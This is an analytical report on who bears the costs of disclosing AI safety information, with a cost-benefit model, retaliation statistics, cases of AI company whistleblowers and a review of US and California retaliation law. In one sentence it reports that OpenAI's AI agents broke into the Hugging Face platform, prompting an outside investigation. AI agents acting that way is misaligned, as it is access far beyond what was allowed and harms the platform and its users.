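# Who Bears the Cost of Transparency in AI Safety, and Should They Be Compensated

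## Why disclosure can cost the person who makes it more than it returns

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it depends on information that few people have at first, such as what a company's own tests found, which safeguard failed, or which promising method did not work. Disclosure means making such information known to a regulator, a company, other researchers or the public. The person who discloses it often loses something by doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

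Four groups can lose more from disclosure than they gain. Employees of AI companies who report dangers or wrongdoing they see at work help regulators and the public, but they risk their jobs and their standing in the industry. Outside testers, often called red-teamers, report flaws in AI systems they do not work on. Their reports give the developer and its users a safer product, but the testers risk a lawsuit or the loss of their access. Public grantees are people and small organisations whose funders publish their grants. Anyone can then check where the money went, but the grantees risk unwanted attention to their names and their work. Researchers who publish negative results (a method did not work, or an expected effect did not appear) save others from repeating the attempt, but they risk spending months on a paper that earns them little credit.

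Most of the available numbers are about whistleblowers (employees who report wrongdoing or danger at their own organisation), mostly in industries other than AI.

### Money, time, legal exposure and reputation

In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny and Fotaki quantify each of the main kinds of cost. In 2018 they surveyed 92 people who had resigned, moved or lost their jobs because they had spoken up about wrongdoing.

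Financial losses are the easiest to count. Of the 60 respondents who gave their earnings before and after, 40 earned less. Kenny and Fotaki added lost income to new expenses and calculated an average cost of £216,987 per person, but a few very large losses pull that average up, and only 42 percent reported costs above £100,000. Lost time is less obvious, but of the 61 who estimated their hours, 24 had spent more than 1,000 hours on their case, or about six months of unpaid full-time work.

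Legal exposure means the risk of a lawsuit or prosecution, and the lawyers' bills that can arise even without one. Among 40 people who estimated their legal costs, 17 had spent less than £10,000 and ten had spent more than £100,000. Disclosure can also damage a career or reputation. Fewer than three in ten of those who answered a question about blacklisting had avoided it, and those who lost work were unemployed for an average of three and a half years. About two thirds of respondents also reported worse health, which probably makes the other problems worse.

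These figures describe how severe the consequences are when disclosure goes badly. They don't show how often that happens, because Kenny and Fotaki left out anyone who spoke up and kept their old role undisturbed. They also found their respondents largely through advocacy groups and suspect that people with such contacts had more support than most, so the true costs for people in this position may be higher.

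Disclosure burdens each group differently. An outside tester with a secure job elsewhere may face little except legal exposure. A researcher with a failed experiment mostly loses time, and a grantee worries mainly about reputation.

### The disclosure decision

Employees weigh the expected costs and benefits before they report, on the standard account that Sussek (2023), in *Minority Whistleblowers*, sets out. A simple version of that weighing works for all four groups. A person discloses when

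$$B + R > c + pL$$

Here *B* is the private benefit of disclosing, including a clear conscience, and *R* is the payment the person can expect. The variable *c* is the certain cost, such as the hours spent and the first legal bill. Retaliation is harm done to someone because they disclosed, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of access; *p* is the probability of retaliation and *L* is the loss if it happens.

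*B* can include practical benefits as well as a clear conscience. Sussek points out that an employee who reports a safety hazard may get to stop working next to it, while one who reports a financial fraud will probably notice little change in daily life. Many AI risks resemble the fraud in this respect, because the harm would fall on strangers or arrive years later.

The available estimates of *p* cluster around a half. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of 30 well-known cases from 15 industries. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI, 2025) surveyed more than 2,800 US employees and put perceived retaliation at 49 percent. *Ombudsman survey participants raise job losses, bullying and harassment*, from the New Zealand Office of the Ombudsman, reports that more than half of those who claimed to have made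 a protected disclosure felt they had suffered retaliation, and 29 percent said they had lost their jobs. Famous cases are probably worse than average, and employers may dispute what employees perceive as retaliation. Still, nobody deciding whether to speak up could sensibly treat the risk as remote.

The inequality leaves out *S*, the value of the disclosure to society, which can be very large. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, estimated that failures over whistleblowing cost the UK's central government about £178 million in the Post Office scandal and £209 million in the collapse of the contractor Carillion. But such benefits, which economists call positive externalities, are spread over taxpayers, customers and patients, who owe the discloser nothing and mostly never learn the discloser's name. When the person who decides whether to disclose bears the cost and other people get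 most of the benefit, disclosure is undersupplied, meaning that some disclosures that would be well worth making do not happen.

Conscience brings *S* back in to some extent, because people who care about the public will count the public's gain as partly their own. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases, but they studied only people who had already blown the whistle. Anyone whose conscience weighed less than the expected cost stayed silent and never appeared on a list of notable whistleblowers, so the 87 percent is compatible with most people in the same position keeping quiet.

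### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows of a safety flaw that the company is hiding. The numbers in this example are invented. Reporting the flaw would be worth 20,000 to the engineer in peace of mind (*B*) and would cost 10,000 in time and legal advice (*c*). The chance of retaliation is 60 percent (*p* = 0.6), and retaliation would cost the engineer 100,000 (*L*). The engineer would not be paid for reporting (*R* = 0). The report would be worth 1,000,000 to society (*S*).

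The engineer's expected cost is 10,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = 70,000, which exceeds the benefit of 20,000 by 50,000. The engineer therefore says nothing, and society forgoes 1,000,000. The shortfall of 50,000 is 5 percent of that loss. There are four ways to close it, one for each of the other terms in the inequality.

| Change | Typical arrangement | What it takes if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
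| Lower *p* | Legal protection | Chance of retaliation falls from 60 percent to below 10 percent |
| Lower *L* | Income support | Loss falls from 100,000 to below about 16,700 |
| Lower *c* | Legal aid | Not enough: with *c* at zero the shortfall is still 40,000 |
| Raise *R* | Payment | An expected payment above 50,000 |

Each of these is demanding on its own but much less so in combination, because the expected loss is *p* times *L*. Suppose a law halves the chance of retaliation and income support halves the loss. The expected loss then drops from 60,000 to 15,000. If legal aid also covers the certain cost, the 20,000 that the engineer places on acting on conscience outweighs the remaining expected loss, and no payment is needed. With the law alone, the engineer would still have stayed silent, and evaluators might have judged the law a failure.

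Payments are usually uncertain. If the engineer has a one in four chance of winning a prize, the prize must exceed 200,000 for its expected value to exceed 50,000. Even that is probably too little, because the inequality treats a gamble as equal to its average. Someone with a mortgage and few savings will see a 60 percent chance of losing 100,000 as worse than a certain loss of 60,000. The inequality also assumes that *R* does not change *B*, but money might crowd out conscience by making a brave act feel like a transaction. Beri and Baker cite a literature review that found conflicting experimental evidence on this.

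### Protection, make-whole compensation and awards

People often use "compensating" whistleblowers to mean any of three different things. Protection is a rule or promise that makes retaliation less likely or less damaging. Make-whole compensation is payment that restores what a discloser lost and no more. An award is payment beyond any loss, usually a share of the penalty the government collects from the wrongdoer.

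Make-whole compensation could be enough, even though it includes no profit. If the engineer were sure of getting the full 100,000 back, only the certain cost of 10,000 would remain, which is less than *B*. But repayment is uncertain. Sussek calculated from records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, that employees win or settle fewer than a quarter of the retaliation complaints they pursue. If the engineer has a one-in-four chance of full repayment, the expected loss falls only from 60,000 to 45,000, and the shortfall is then 35,000.

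A whistleblower award has no fixed relation to what the whistleblower lost. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, so someone who suffered no retaliation can receive millions. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time, but was paid nothing because the SEC had collected nothing from the wrongdoer when it issued its final order.

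*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI, observes that some American statutes give a whistleblower only the right to sue over retaliation, while others add a financial reward. The right to sue may protect employees by deterring retaliation, and the proceeds of a suit may repay their losses as make-whole compensation, but neither amounts to paying people to come forward.

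### Why disclosure is hard to measure

If this account is right, people should disclose more when they lose less by doing so or are better compensated. This is hard to test because it requires knowing the disclosure rate, which is the share of people holding safety-relevant information who pass it on. An agency can count the reports it receives, but to calculate the rate it would also have to count the people who knew something and kept quiet.

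In ECI's survey, 64 percent of US employees who saw misconduct in 2023 reported it, down from 71 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2017. A 2024 Ethisphere study, cited by EY, found a lower rate of 50 percent, although 93 percent of employees said they would be willing to report misconduct. The gap between willingness and reporting is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on what people say they would do. Both surveys also miss misconduct that employees didn't recognise or weren't prepared to mention to a pollster.

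Counts of reports are a worse measure, because they depend on both how many incidents occur and what share of them employees report. Suppose a new law cuts the number of dangerous incidents at AI companies from 100 a year to 50, and employees report 25 of the 50, where they used to report 30 of the 100. Reports have fallen by a sixth, even though the law has both reduced incidents and raised the disclosure rate from 30 percent to 50 percent.

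Sussek found a way to separate changes in reporting from changes in hazards. Public attention to LGBTQ+ people in the United States rises sharply every June, during Pride Month, which Sussek reasoned might make retaliation against them less likely. Companies do not install machine guards or fall protection for a single month, so a jump in safety complaints in June should reflect a change in reporting. Complaints to OSHA did rise in counties without explicit legal protection for LGBTQ+ employees, relative to counties with it. In a separate survey experiment, LGBTQ+ respondents were more willing to report misconduct in June and less worried about retaliation. This is decent evidence that the risk of retaliation affects whether people speak up. The study would be hard to repeat for AI companies, because their products and practices can change a good deal in a month.

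### More reports, or better ones

A higher count can also be worth very little. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and roughly 12,000 of them came from two people. It made awards to 48 individuals that year. (Those awards mostly reward older tips, so dividing one number by the other does not give a success rate.)

Casey and Niblett, in *Noise Reduction*, model how generous awards can attract weak tips. An employee reports fraud when *r* > *c*/(*qD*), where *r* is the whistleblower's share of the damages *D*, *c* is the cost of reporting and *q* is the chance that the claim succeeds. In their example, the damages are $20 million and the cost is $250,000. An employee with solid proof, whose claim is certain to succeed, will report for any share above 1.25 percent. One who has heard a rumour, with a 10 percent chance of success, needs more than 12.5 percent. A 10 percent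 award therefore attracts only employees with proof, while a 25 percent award also attracts those who have heard rumours.

That matters because the imaginary agency can afford only 50 investigations. If it receives 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones and cannot tell them apart, it will catch about ten of the 100 frauds. A firm then expects to pay $2 million in damages for a fraud that earns it $6 million, so it carries on.

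(Casey and Niblett give the figure as $4 million, which leads to the same result.) Lowering the cost of reporting has a similar effect to raising the award. With *c* at zero, anyone who has a hunch and sees any chance of payment will report, so stronger protection can also lower the average quality of tips.

The seriousness of this problem depends on how easily an agency can sort good tips from bad. Casey and Niblett assume that it cannot do so without a full investigation, though they concede that some real tips are laughable and others plainly strong. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo write that false reports have not been a major problem for several US programmes. They argue that where retaliation is severe, larger rewards should come with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. A new AI regulator with few technical staff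 would arguably fit Casey and Niblett's assumption better than the SEC does.

Other people also adjust to whistleblowing. In a model that HKUST (2025) summarises, enforcers who expect tips investigate less when none arrive, and under some conditions more whistleblowing makes audits worse. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes another model, in which very large rewards lead managers to stop telling their staff about defects. Neither result comes from real-world data. But if the second holds in practice, disclosure rates could mislead, since the share of informed employees who speak up could rise while the number of informed employees fell, and the public could learn less.

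## What AI company employees lose when they speak up

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI after two years of work on governance and forecasting. He had lost confidence that the company would develop advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although employees who didn't sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or share-like rights they had already earned.

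*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises insiders at AI companies, reports that Kokotajlo put his OpenAI equity at about 85 percent of his family's net worth and that news outlets later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. If both figures are right, the family's net worth was $2 million to $2.4 million with the equity and $300,000 to $350,000 without it. Both figures are rough because OpenAI's shares had no public market price.

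When Kokotajlo gave up the equity, he wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but did not yet know what he would want to say. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from sharing secrets. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where he described his decision, suggested raising money to replace a substantial part of the equity, partly to set a precedent. Kokotajlo replied that his family was doing fine.

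Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the exit agreements in Vox, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and the company added in a memo that it never had. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

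It would be a mistake to record the cost of this disclosure as zero because the equity survived. When Kokotajlo made his decision he believed he was giving it up, and so would anyone else in his position that spring. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, by an estimate on LessWrong that AIWI cites, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo came along. Nobody can check that, because the agreements also forbade signatories to acknowledge that they existed. But even if a handful of others refused, the threat worked on almost everyone. (Many of those who signed may have had nothing critical to say, so this is not a disclosure rate.)

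Speaking up can also be expensive for employees who have signed a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive who has criticised the company, had signed one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports a statement by a member of Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order Meta had obtained against her. At that rate, 40 breaches would cost as much as Kokotajlo stood to lose. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it.

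### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo helped organise it. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

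Four of the letter's 13 signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. Of the seven who gave their names, six had already left the companies they had worked for, and only Neel Nanda still worked at his, Google DeepMind. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if employees fear retaliation most while they still have a salary and unvested shares to lose.

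The people who signed by name have mostly done well since. Nanda leads a DeepMind team that studies what neural networks learn internally. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. AIWI could not establish where Ramana Kumar works now, and Carroll Wainwright's employer is undisclosed. Their careers show no sign of the blacklisting that most of Kenny and Fotaki's respondents reported in the UK.

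I wouldn't generalise from that to the whole industry, but there are reasons to think the contrast is partly real. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and a network of safety organisations regards a record of speaking up as a qualification. The group also had free representation from Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, which reduced their legal fees, one of the certain costs of speaking up. However, the letter was about risks and company culture in general. An engineer who exposes a concealed flaw in a specific product gives the employer a much stronger motive to retaliate and rival employers more reason to hesitate before hiring them.

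In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. Five US senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. No SEC action on the complaint has become public.

### Six names and sixteen anonymous cases

Kokotajlo and the letter are one of the six named cases in a collection that AIWI published in 2026. AIWI started with more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies, then focused on those about AI safety or the leading AI developers. It has published 22 so far, 16 of them anonymous. The researchers worked from public material, such as news reports and congressional records, and invited the whistleblowers to review the drafts. They did not contact the companies, so the accounts probably favor the whistleblowers.

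The other five people had very different experiences:

| Whistleblower | What they raised | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned after about a month of seeking answers internally |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models | Lost her job after executives blocked a paper; Google called it a resignation |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Internal evidence that its products caused harm | Testified publicly and influenced EU and UK law |
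| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual output from an image generator | Still works at Microsoft |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety hazards at work and in its cars | Won two legal cases, received about £10,000, still unemployed |

AIWI counts three of the six people as founders of organisations that work on AI accountability, and concludes that personal outcomes are not universally negative. That conclusion is fair, but any such collection may miss people who lost a job quietly and left the industry, because they are harder to find than founders. Krupski is the person here most comparable to the respondents in the UK survey. Although he won, his compensation was only about a twentieth of their average cost.

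AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke up anonymously, nearly all of them to journalists. Some cases involve a single person, while one involves more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. An anonymous Meta employee exposed an internal policy that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta revised the policy, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

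AIWI points out that these 16 cases from one year outnumber the named cases it documented across nearly a decade, but the two counts are only loosely comparable. Some of the 16 do not really involve an AI employee reporting a danger. One concerns delays to a data-centre project, and another relies partly on Pentagon officials. A single newspaper story can also draw on several anonymous sources, whereas each named whistleblower counts as a separate case. Still, the xAI and OpenAI examples show that many insiders now prefer to speak anonymously and can have some effect by doing so.

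Anonymity lowers the chance of retaliation but doesn't remove it. In February 2026 a person familiar with the matter told *The Information* that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it news articles containing leaked information, and it searched for the people who had had access to that information. This kind of search is more dangerous to a source who was one of five people to read a document than to one of 400. The most serious safety findings are often known to only a few people at first.

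### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI behaviour, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

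*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three former employees give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove that access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI said he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the dismissal pretextual.

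OpenAI rejects all of this, saying an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader even endorsed the recommendations in the three researchers' letter, including keeping outside safety evaluators inside the company.

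It is hard to know whom to believe because OpenAI has not published the details, and both accounts could be partly true. Someone who briefs an outside investigator regularly handles sensitive information, and may break a rule about it just by doing the job. A company that wanted to remove that person could easily find a violation. But a company that lets investigators in also has a legitimate interest in controlling which secrets they see, and it may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without making things worse.

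The vagueness harms colleagues who are deciding whether to raise a concern, regardless of who is right. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it, so they may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The three say that this is already happening and that current staff are afraid to speak, though no one has measured this independently.

A similar dispute had followed OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026. The executive had opposed the company's plans for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI told the executive that the dismissal was for discriminating against a male colleague. The executive called the allegation false, and OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to any concern the executive had raised.

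None of the three researchers dismissed in the autumn appears to have filed a lawsuit or a complaint with a regulator, and they might not have a strong claim. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that California law protects employees who disclose to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but that this doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted rightly. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission also opened inquiries that autumn, but into OpenAI's cybersecurity and safety practices, not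 the dismissals.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Some people who speak up leave on their own. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests. He had been there for four, so he left with no Anthropic equity. He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

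Nobody has published the value of what Coxon gave up. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, expected Anthropic's stock market listing to make the average employee worth more than $40 million. That average is a poor guide to his loss, because at least 400 early hires were in line for $100 million or more each, and someone who joined in the spring of 2026 would have received shares at a much higher starting price. His loss could plausibly have been a small fraction of the average and still more than most people earn in several years.

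Coxon's loss was different in kind from Kokotajlo's. OpenAI could have chosen to let Kokotajlo keep his vested equity, and eventually did. Coxon's equity had not vested, and he lost it simply by leaving. In the disclosure inequality, that loss belongs to the certain cost *c*, and no law against retaliation would have reduced it. He could have waited two months, or spoken while staying. Key Anthropic staff publicly endorsed his view and kept their jobs, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

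Leaving early gave Coxon some credibility. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are marketing, though his shares in a competitor complicate the point a little. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared competition would push it to. Companies presumably tolerate this kind of warning about where the industry is heading more than they tolerate accusations of wrongdoing.

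### How much whistleblowers lose in other industries

All these cases are anecdotes, and most are famous. Larger studies from other industries give a better idea of the typical loss, although their estimates differ.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied up to 1,168 whistleblowers who had brought cases under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower than that of matched colleagues, with the losses concentrated in the lower ranks. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that would be a painful but not ruinous loss of about $4,400 to $5,200 annually.

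The study is valuable because it matches whistleblowers with similar colleagues. When the government catches a company committing fraud and the business shrinks, everyone who works there may earn less, including people who never spoke up. If a survey only compares a whistleblower's income before and after, the whole fall looks like a result of whistleblowing. Comparing the whistleblower with a similar colleague removes the part of the loss that both suffered. Matching still can't completely isolate the effect of whistleblowing, because the people who sue may have been more quarrelsome or more principled than the colleagues who didn't, or already on bad terms with their managers, and any of these could affect their later pay.

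An average loss of 8 percent could also include some very large losses. If nine whistleblowers in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 80 percent, the average is 8 percent. Someone deciding whether to speak up can't know whether they will be the tenth, and a person with dependants might reasonably care more about that risk than about the average.

Kenny and Fotaki's UK survey covers only people who had resigned, moved or lost their jobs. Its figures come from memory, and people who have spent years in a dispute may remember their losses as larger or smaller than they were. But the survey includes losses that a study of income would miss. If a whistleblower returns to the old salary after 1,000 hours of unpaid work on the case and £100,000 in legal bills, a comparison of salaries will show no loss.

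Beri and Baker used a third method, drawing 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020. Over 90 percent were insiders, and roughly 80 percent of those were mid-level employees or executives. The typical whistleblower was middle-aged, well educated and doing well at a large organisation. Random selection kept the researchers from picking cases that suited them, but it did not make the lists representative. Journalists are more likely to write about a whistleblower whose company punished them than about one whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem. The retaliation rate Beri and Baker found is therefore probably higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general.

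| Study | Who is in it | What it measures best | Likely bias for whistleblowers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | People who brought False Claims Act cases | Lost income compared with similar colleagues | Misses hours and legal bills |
| Kenny and Fotaki | People who resigned, moved or lost jobs | Time, legal bills and other personal costs | Overstates the typical loss |
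| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known cases | Who whistleblowers are and how often retaliation occurs | Overstates the rate of retaliation |

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The first study describes an average across many cases, while the UK survey describes what happens when things go wrong. If most whistleblowers lost fairly little and a minority lost nearly everything, all three studies would have found roughly what they did.

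### An employee paid in shares

Researchers at leading AI companies most resemble the people in Beri and Baker's sample, who were educated, successful, and in the middle or upper ranks of large organisations. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result suggests that such researchers have less reason to fear losing income than their junior colleagues do. But we can learn little from either study about people who receive a large part of their pay in equity.

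CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* reports, using data from Equilar, that stock awards at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees. Suppose an employee receives an award of that size, vesting evenly over four years, and a salary of $300,000. (The vesting schedule and salary are invented.) If the company dismisses the employee after one year, the employee keeps $375,000 of the equity and loses $1,125,000. If the next job pays 8 percent less, the employee also loses $24,000 a year in salary. At that rate, the lost salary would take about 47 years to equal the lost equity, so a study that looked only at salaries would miss most of this loss.

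The next employer may also offer equity, which could make the net loss much smaller. The Right to Warn signatories who moved to Anthropic may even have come out ahead financially, because Anthropic's value has risen since. This makes reputation unusually important in AI. A dismissed researcher could lose millions if a few companies blacklisted them, but a job at just one of those companies could make up for the dismissal.

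Equity also creates a cost that salaried whistleblowers in other industries mostly don't face: a damaging disclosure can reduce the value of the employee's own shares, even if no one retaliates. An employee with $40 million in company stock loses $400,000 if the news lowers the price by 1 percent. But an employee who has sold even a tenth of that holding can afford a lawyer and live without a salary for a long time. Equity can therefore make disclosure harder or easier, depending on whether the shares have vested and whether the employee can sell them. Disclosure is probably hardest for someone with a large holding that is mostly unvested.

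Many people who see safety problems are not in that position. At xAI, the workers who reported that users were asking its chatbot, Grok, for child sexual abuse material were annotators, who label and review AI training data. They are unlikely to have millions in equity or rival companies competing to hire them. The False Claims Act evidence on lower-ranking employees is a better guide to what they could lose than Kokotajlo's case, and Krupski's £10,000 and continuing unemployment are a more realistic warning than anything that happened to the letter's signatories.

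## Laws against retaliation and what they repay

A law against retaliation can lower both the chance of retaliation (*p*), by making it expensive, and the loss (*L*), by compensating for some of it. How much it lowers either depends on drafting details that are easy to overlook. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent company. Congress fixed the wording in 2010.

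No federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Separate statutes cover workers in railways, food and other industries, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, and everyone else depends on state law. For most people who build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, that is California law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says Sarbanes-Oxley may also cover staff at publicly traded AI companies, but only if they report something like securities fraud.

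### The steps of a retaliation claim

California's AI law, SB 53, and the main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), take a claim through much the same steps:

1. The employee makes a protected report. The subject and the recipient both have to fit the statute, and so does the employee's own role. The employee doesn't have to be right, but must have reasonable grounds.
2. The employer does something harmful in return. The federal bill lists dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment, and adds any other discrimination in working conditions.
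3. The employee shows that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it was probably one of the reasons.
4. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard than the employee has to meet.
5. If the employer fails, the court or agency orders a remedy.

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who reported a danger in March and missed two deadlines in April. The engineer only has to show that the report played a part in the dismissal. The company then has to show that it would have dismissed the engineer over the deadlines alone. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers this division of the burden best practice. It also proposes adding a rule from another California law, SB 497, under which a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within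 90 days of the report.

Employees still usually lose. Sussek found that they win or settle fewer than a quarter of the OSHA complaints they pursue. That figure includes complaints under statutes less favourable to employees than these, but it suggests that a good legal test may not give them a good chance of winning.

Claims can also take years. Under the federal bill, an employee must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can seek a jury trial in federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days. The employee has six years from the retaliation to sue, or three from discovering the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten. But the bill takes its complaint procedure from an aviation statute that gives employees only 90 days to file. Unless Congress changes that, an employee who spends four months looking for a lawyer may miss the deadline.

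### What a successful claimant recovers

A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case under the federal bill would get their old job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. Even with doubled pay, an AI researcher could recover less than they lost, because the bill does not say whether "back pay" includes shares.

Take the employee from the previous section, who earns $300,000 a year and holds a $1.5 million share award that vests over four years. The company dismisses this employee after one year for a protected report. The employee is out of work for 18 months, wins the case and does not go back. (The numbers are still invented, and they ignore interest and changes in the share price.)

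| | Back pay excludes shares | Back pay includes shares |
|---|---|---|
| Salary lost in 18 months | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Shares that would have vested in 18 months | Not counted | $562,500 |
| Doubled back pay | $900,000 | $2,025,000 |
| Actual loss, counting all unvested shares | $1,575,000 | $1,575,000 |
| Portion of the loss repaid | 57 percent | 129 percent |

The left-hand column shows the pessimistic case. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets courts count lost equity, either as back pay or as other damages, but they call the case law thin and contested. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court recently held that stock options are not wages. Courts have also called equity losses speculative, and shares in a private company are especially hard to value.

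Before speaking up, the employee also has to allow for the chance of losing the case. If *w* is the chance of winning and *s* is the portion of the loss that the court repays, the expected loss after retaliation falls from *L* to

$$L(1 - ws)$$

If a whistleblower has a one-in-four chance of winning and would recover 57 percent of the loss, the law reduces the expected loss by about 14 percent, or by 32 percent if shares count. Neither reduction would persuade many people to speak up who would otherwise stay quiet, so a law like this has to help mainly by deterring retaliation.

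The expected payout may not deter much retaliation. In the example, it is $225,000 if shares don't count. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that a company might spend on stock compensation. The payout would be 0.01 percent of that amount. They propose a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation, and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate deliberately. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation.

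Winning a retaliation case doesn't restore everything an employee lost. Courts can order an employer to pay legal fees, but they can't give back the 1,000 hours that many of Kenny and Fotaki's respondents had put into their cases. Damages can't make other companies willing to hire the employee. The federal bill also doesn't mention immigration status, although many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Someone who has to leave the country after a dismissal will find it much harder to pursue a claim. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, starting when they make a credible showing of retaliation rather than when they win.

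### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It made two separate changes to what California's AI employees can report.

The first is to create new legal duties. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. California already protected all employees who report legal violations, so it now protects any employee who tells the government that a company has broken one of these rules. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as the law's major success.

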